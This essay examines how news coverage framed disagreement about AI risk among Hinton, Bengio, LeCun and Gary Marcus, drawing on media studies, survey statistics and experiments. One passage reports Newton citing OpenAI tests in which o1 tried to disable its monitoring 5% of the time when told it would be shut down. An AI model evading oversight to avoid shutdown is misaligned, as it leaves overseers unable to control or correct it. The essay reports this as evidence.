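Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and LeCun received the 2018 Turing Award in 2019, and journalists began calling them the "godfathers of AI". The nickname became newsworthy in spring 2023, when Hinton left Google to warn about AI. "A few months ago, I suddenly changed my mind," he told an audience in Cambridge, according to New Statesman's *The men who made the future* (2023).

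The Associated Press reported Hinton's warning in May 2023, in a story carried by Fortune (2023) and by TRT World as *Scientists warn of AI dangers but disagree on solutions*. It introduced LeCun, by then a professor at NYU for 20 years, as a researcher "who works at Facebook parent Meta", and noted that of Hinton, LeCun and Bengio, only Bengio had not taken a job with a technology giant. The story went beyond a yes-or-no split by also quoting Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, who complained that Hinton was skipping over the harm AI already does.

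Four weeks later, Pringle (2023) opened her Fortune article, *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets*, by writing that the three godfathers "aren't thrilled" with how AI is evolving, which counted LeCun among the worried. On June 15 her colleague Taylor wrote that two of the three were fearful and LeCun was "more optimistic". LeCun had not changed his mind in the 15 days between the two articles.

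Taylor's headline contrasted LeCun with "almost half of CEOs". At a Yale meeting, 42% of 119 chief executives had said that AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. But the other 58% said this could never happen and that they weren't worried, so LeCun agreed with the majority. The respondents included the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola, whose opinions are poor evidence about AI.

That same month, New Statesman wrote that "one major researcher" found the fears entirely unfounded. This made LeCun sound like a lone dissenter, although Melanie Mitchell argued on his side in the Munk Debate that June.

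In October 2023 VentureBeat added Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain who shares LeCun's view, making the split two against two. The same article mentioned that Hinton and Bengio had joined 22 other academics and experts in asking companies and governments to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. If those 22 count too, the split is 24 to two.

| Article | Date | How it describes LeCun | How expert opinion looks |
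|---|---|---|---|
| Pringle | May 2023 | One of three "godfathers" | All three are unhappy |
| Taylor | June 2023 | Chief AI scientist at Meta, also a professor at NYU | Two worried, one not |
| New Statesman | June 2023 | Meta's chief AI scientist | Widespread fear, one major dissenter |
| VentureBeat | October 2023 | Meta's chief AI scientist | Two against two |
| NDTV | October 2026 | "AI pioneer" | Many in the industry worried, some not |

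The last article in the table, NDTV's *Trump Doesn't Understand AI, Says Godfather Of AI*, used the nickname "Godfather of AI" only for Hinton. It paired LeCun with another doubter, Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the 2008 housing crash. The same month, Constantin introduced LeCun as a Turing Award winner and mentioned his company, AMI Labs.

Reporters usually identified LeCun by his company, even when they identified his opponent by a university. The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can't agree on how dangerous it is* called him "Meta AI head" and Bengio a "Université de Montréal prof". The difference matters because the argument was partly about who is independent. Business Insider reported that Bengio advised governments to "listen to independent voices" as well as to technology companies. Still, omitting Meta would have been worse than omitting NYU, since Meta was LeCun's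 main employer and had a stake in regulation.

### How little a 2-1 split tells

Suppose that a share *p* of all AI researchers is worried about catastrophe and somebody picks three researchers at random. The chance that exactly two of them are worried is

3p²(1 − p)

A random sample of three researchers has a 0.375 chance of containing two who are worried and one who isn't if half the field is worried, and a 0.243 chance if 90% is. That split is only about one and a half times as likely in the evenly divided field. Someone who first thought the two cases equally probable should then be only about 61% confident that the field is evenly divided.

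The split is also compatible with a field in which most people are not worried. If only 36% are worried, the share of NLP researchers in Bowman's survey who found a catastrophe plausible, the chance that exactly two out of three would be worried is 0.249, almost the same as if 90% were. A standard 95% confidence interval for the worried share, based on two out of three, runs from about 9% to 99%.

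These figures assume a random draw, but the award committee chose the three for their work on neural networks, much of it decades old, and not for their skill at forecasting. Their opinions are also not independent, because they are old friends who follow one another's arguments. Bengio told the Associated Press that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns.

The share of worried laureates also depends on the date, because Hinton's change of mind alone moved it by 33 percentage points. The same change would hardly show up in a survey of 2,000 people. Journalists also had a reason to write about these three laureates, because their disagreement made a more interesting story than agreement would have.

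*But experts don't all agree about the risks*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the split among the three laureates as a sign that AI is still at a stage like alchemy. It contrasts them with the scientists of the Manhattan Project, practically all of whom, it claims, would have agreed that nuclear war could be a global catastrophe. The conclusion may be right, since a mature science of AI would probably let experts agree on more. The comparison is uneven, though, because the physicists could calculate what their bomb would do if used, while LeCun and Hinton disagree about how a machine that nobody has built would behave. Surveys are also much better evidence of a divided field than a disagreement among three people.

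### Which academics get into the news

The press tends to concentrate on a few AI experts, and the godfathers are an extreme case. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a Reuters Institute study by Oxford researchers, counted how often 114 major news outlets mentioned the 150 most cited academic AI specialists in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States, in coverage up to September 2019. Ten people received 76.9% of the mentions in Britain, and ten received 70% in the United States. More than half of the specialists in each country were never mentioned.

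Being highly cited by other researchers made no measurable difference to how often the press mentioned a specialist. However, the 16% of specialists with industry ties received 64.8% of the mentions, more than nine times as many per person as the others. The researchers' statistical model gave even larger ratios, though with a lot of uncertainty. Company press offices may explain part of this. Fame may also lead to industry ties, because companies like to hire academics who are already famous. Some journalists admitted reusing quotations from other outlets, so a person who appears once is likely to appear again.

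The study predates ChatGPT and does not name the specialists, but LeCun held exactly the combination of posts that it often found in the news. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) later found a similar pattern in New York Times articles from January to March 2024, where 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. It also found that reporters tended to cast academics and other outsiders as skeptics or contrarians, whatever they were claiming. Barakat's sample covers one newspaper for three months, and she works for a firm that is critical of the industry's influence, but her finding about outsiders describes much of what happened to Marcus.

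### Marcus and the word "skeptic"

In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton divided AI's critics into two camps in his Platformer article *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. One camp, mostly people outside the AI companies, believed that AI "is fake and sucks". The other, mostly people who build or study AI systems, believed that it is "real and dangerous". Newton agreed with the second camp.

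His evidence that AI was real included ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and the quarter of a trillion dollars that technology companies planned to spend on infrastructure the next year. As evidence that AI was dangerous, he cited OpenAI's tests of its o1 model. When the testers indicated to o1 that it would be shut down for acting on its goal and that someone was monitoring it, it tried to disable the monitoring 5% of the time.

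Newton then described the first camp as arguing that LLMs only predict text, that larger ones bring diminishing returns, and that these limits are permanent, so the investment will never pay off. He thought people in the camp also concluded, but rarely said, that superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon, if ever, and that LLMs will fade away like other Silicon Valley fads. He wrote that he had "come to associate" this view with Marcus, whom he introduced as a professor emeritus at NYU. He conceded that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly", but thought his arguments helped people who did.

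Marcus replied the next day in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He wrote that he had told Newton by email that AGI would come but would need new ideas, and that he expected LLMs to survive as one tool among many. He called Newton's two camps a false choice, since he had long argued that unreliable AI can be dangerous. He also objected to Newton treating him as the whole movement and listed more than a dozen other critics, including Davis and Bender.

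Marcus described his own views accurately. He wanted governments to prepare in case he was wrong about LLMs, and wrote that if there was a 5% chance of that, work on a global treaty should start immediately, since treaties tend to take a decade. But Newton made a separate claim about Marcus's readers, which Marcus could not refute by stating his own beliefs. Some people may well have concluded from Marcus's articles that they could ignore AI. Newton did not name any, though, and Marcus fairly complained that he was being blamed for what unnamed people might think.

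Other writers also thought two camps were too few. Benjamin Riley, an educator, proposed at least nine groups in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, according to Willison (2024), a programmer Riley placed among the "Technical AI Skeptics". Karpf argued in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* that AI is real but the hype about it is manufactured. Newton stood by his framing, according to *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, a follow-up in Marcus's newsletter.

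Newton divided opinion into two camps, which made anyone who doubted the capabilities of LLMs seem to deny that they were dangerous. The broadcaster CGTN's headline for Marcus's 2023 interview with AFP had a similar effect. It called the threat of extinction "overblown" but left out his qualification, "at least for now".

VentureBeat made the opposite mistake in its article on the four pioneers. It contrasted their quarrel with an earlier "united front of AI positivity". As an example, it noted that Hinton and LeCun had both rejected Marcus's claim that deep learning had hit a wall. But their confidence that deep learning would work did not mean they thought it would be safe. Hinton became worried because he decided that machine intelligence could surpass human intelligence.

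In September 2026 The Nation used a harsher label in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. The article criticized progressives who had dismissed the Hugging Face break-in and the warnings that followed as marketing. Its examples included Bender, Timnit Gebru and Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University. Newport accuses AI companies of "doom trolling", or frightening people to impress investors. Bender had argued in 2023 that talk of AI taking over the world is hype because it makes the software seem "magically" powerful.

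In this case, the critics themselves had moved from doubting AI's capability to doubting one kind of danger. The Nation had a good answer to the marketing theory. It argued that the marketing was failing, citing a Pew poll in which the share of American adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. But "risk deniers" is a poor name for Bender and Gebru, who have spent years warning about other harms from AI. The label fits Marcus even less, since he was soon demanding a recall of AI agents.

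### Is this false balance?

The word "denier" suggests that the facts are settled, as in climate science. Critics of climate coverage call it "false balance" when reporters give two sides equal space although the evidence strongly favors one. A reporter who quotes one dissenter for every mainstream climate scientist can make a near-consensus look like an even split.

The idea arguably applies to AI. An article that sets LeCun against Bengio presents LeCun, who calls the risk negligible, as representing half of expert opinion, while half of the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey put the risk at 10% or more. Giving too much room to dismissal could also be harmful. *Big bang, low bar*, a journal article on how the public discusses risk, criticizes the editors of *Nature* for urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". It defends the principle that the worse a possible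 disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

The argument against calling this coverage false balance is that there is no expert consensus for it to misrepresent. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction the way climate scientists check their models against more than a century of temperature measurements. Researchers' estimates vary enormously, and even specialists disagree about how to approach the question. If editors dropped LeCun, they would give readers the false impression that experts agree.

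Whether LeCun represents a minority also depends on the question. About three-quarters of the researchers in the same survey gave extinction or permanent disempowerment less than a 25% chance, so he is with the majority in thinking that AI probably won't destroy humanity. He is in the minority on whether the danger deserves serious attention. Many articles about the godfathers blur these two questions, so readers cannot tell which majority is meant. The charge of false balance is fair when an article presents LeCun's view as half of expert opinion on the second question. Reporters could avoid the problem by giving each person's estimate and reasons, and saying how common that estimate is.

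### What coverage contained and what it did to readers

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) studied 5,846 articles that 18 popular English-language news sites published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. A program labeled each sentence that mentioned AI with the kinds of situation it described, such as a warning or a statement. The share of articles with at least one label related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and labels for warnings became three times as common. Labels for statements and leadership also became more common, which the researchers took as a sign that experts and leaders were playing a larger part.

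The sites' average output on AI also rose, from 132 articles a month to 842. With both the total and the share growing, the number of articles touching on danger rose from about 50 a month to about 377. Most of that increase came from the growth in coverage, since the number would still have reached about 317 if the share had stayed at 37.7%.

Two people also read 400 of the sentences about danger. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of them before the release and 64% after it, and the other gave 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from specific problems such as fraud, but vague threats also roughly doubled. The study therefore does not show that extinction came to dominate the news. It also left out subscription sites such as The New York Times.

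Other research suggests that most coverage has not been alarmist. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes coverage as generally positive and led by industry. It cites a 2018 study of British news in which nearly 60% of articles were tied to companies' products, initiatives or announcements. Both descriptions can be correct, since coverage can express more worry than it used to and still be mostly positive.

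Cho and others had complained that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of The New York Times. One group read five items about existential risks, another read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, and how much those outcomes would matter.

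The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were, in points, after people read about existential risks.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42* | +0.11* |

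*Not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, about three would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance. The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk without consistently making them less worried about anything else. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. The only result that supports the complaint, the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, narrowly missed significance, and the larger Study 3 did not reproduce it.

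These experiments measured people's opinions just after they had read a few headlines, so they cannot show whether discussion of extinction takes up space in newspapers or time in Senate hearings.

Near-term harms also seem to move people more. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They found that concern rose when the messages were about subjects such as jobs and mental health, and argued that warnings of extinction had failed to mobilize the public. Several of them work for organizations that want to mobilize people, so they had a practical interest in the result, but it agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's findings.

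### Whether NYU's name made a difference

None of these studies provides direct evidence that NYU's name shaped what people think academics believe. Hoes and Gilardi varied the kind of risk in the headlines but not the experts or their employers. The Reuters Institute researchers counted how often academics appeared in the news but did not ask what readers thought of them.

The closest thing to evidence that NYU's name influenced readers is Newton's remark that Marcus's arguments gave the "fake and sucks" view "academic credentials and a sheen of empirical rigor". This is one journalist's opinion of Marcus's standing, and Newton did not claim that NYU in particular impressed anyone. Marcus thought Newton's essay gave his credentials too little attention, and complained that it left out his six books and his Senate testimony. NYU's name probably had less chance to influence readers in LeCun's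 case, because reporters usually introduced him by mentioning Meta or his prize.

A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle the question. Researchers could show people the same quotation from LeCun, attributed to an NYU professor, to Meta's former chief AI scientist or to a Turing Award winner, and ask what percentage of AI researchers agree with him. Each person would see one version. If the answers had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, about 400 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between any two versions.
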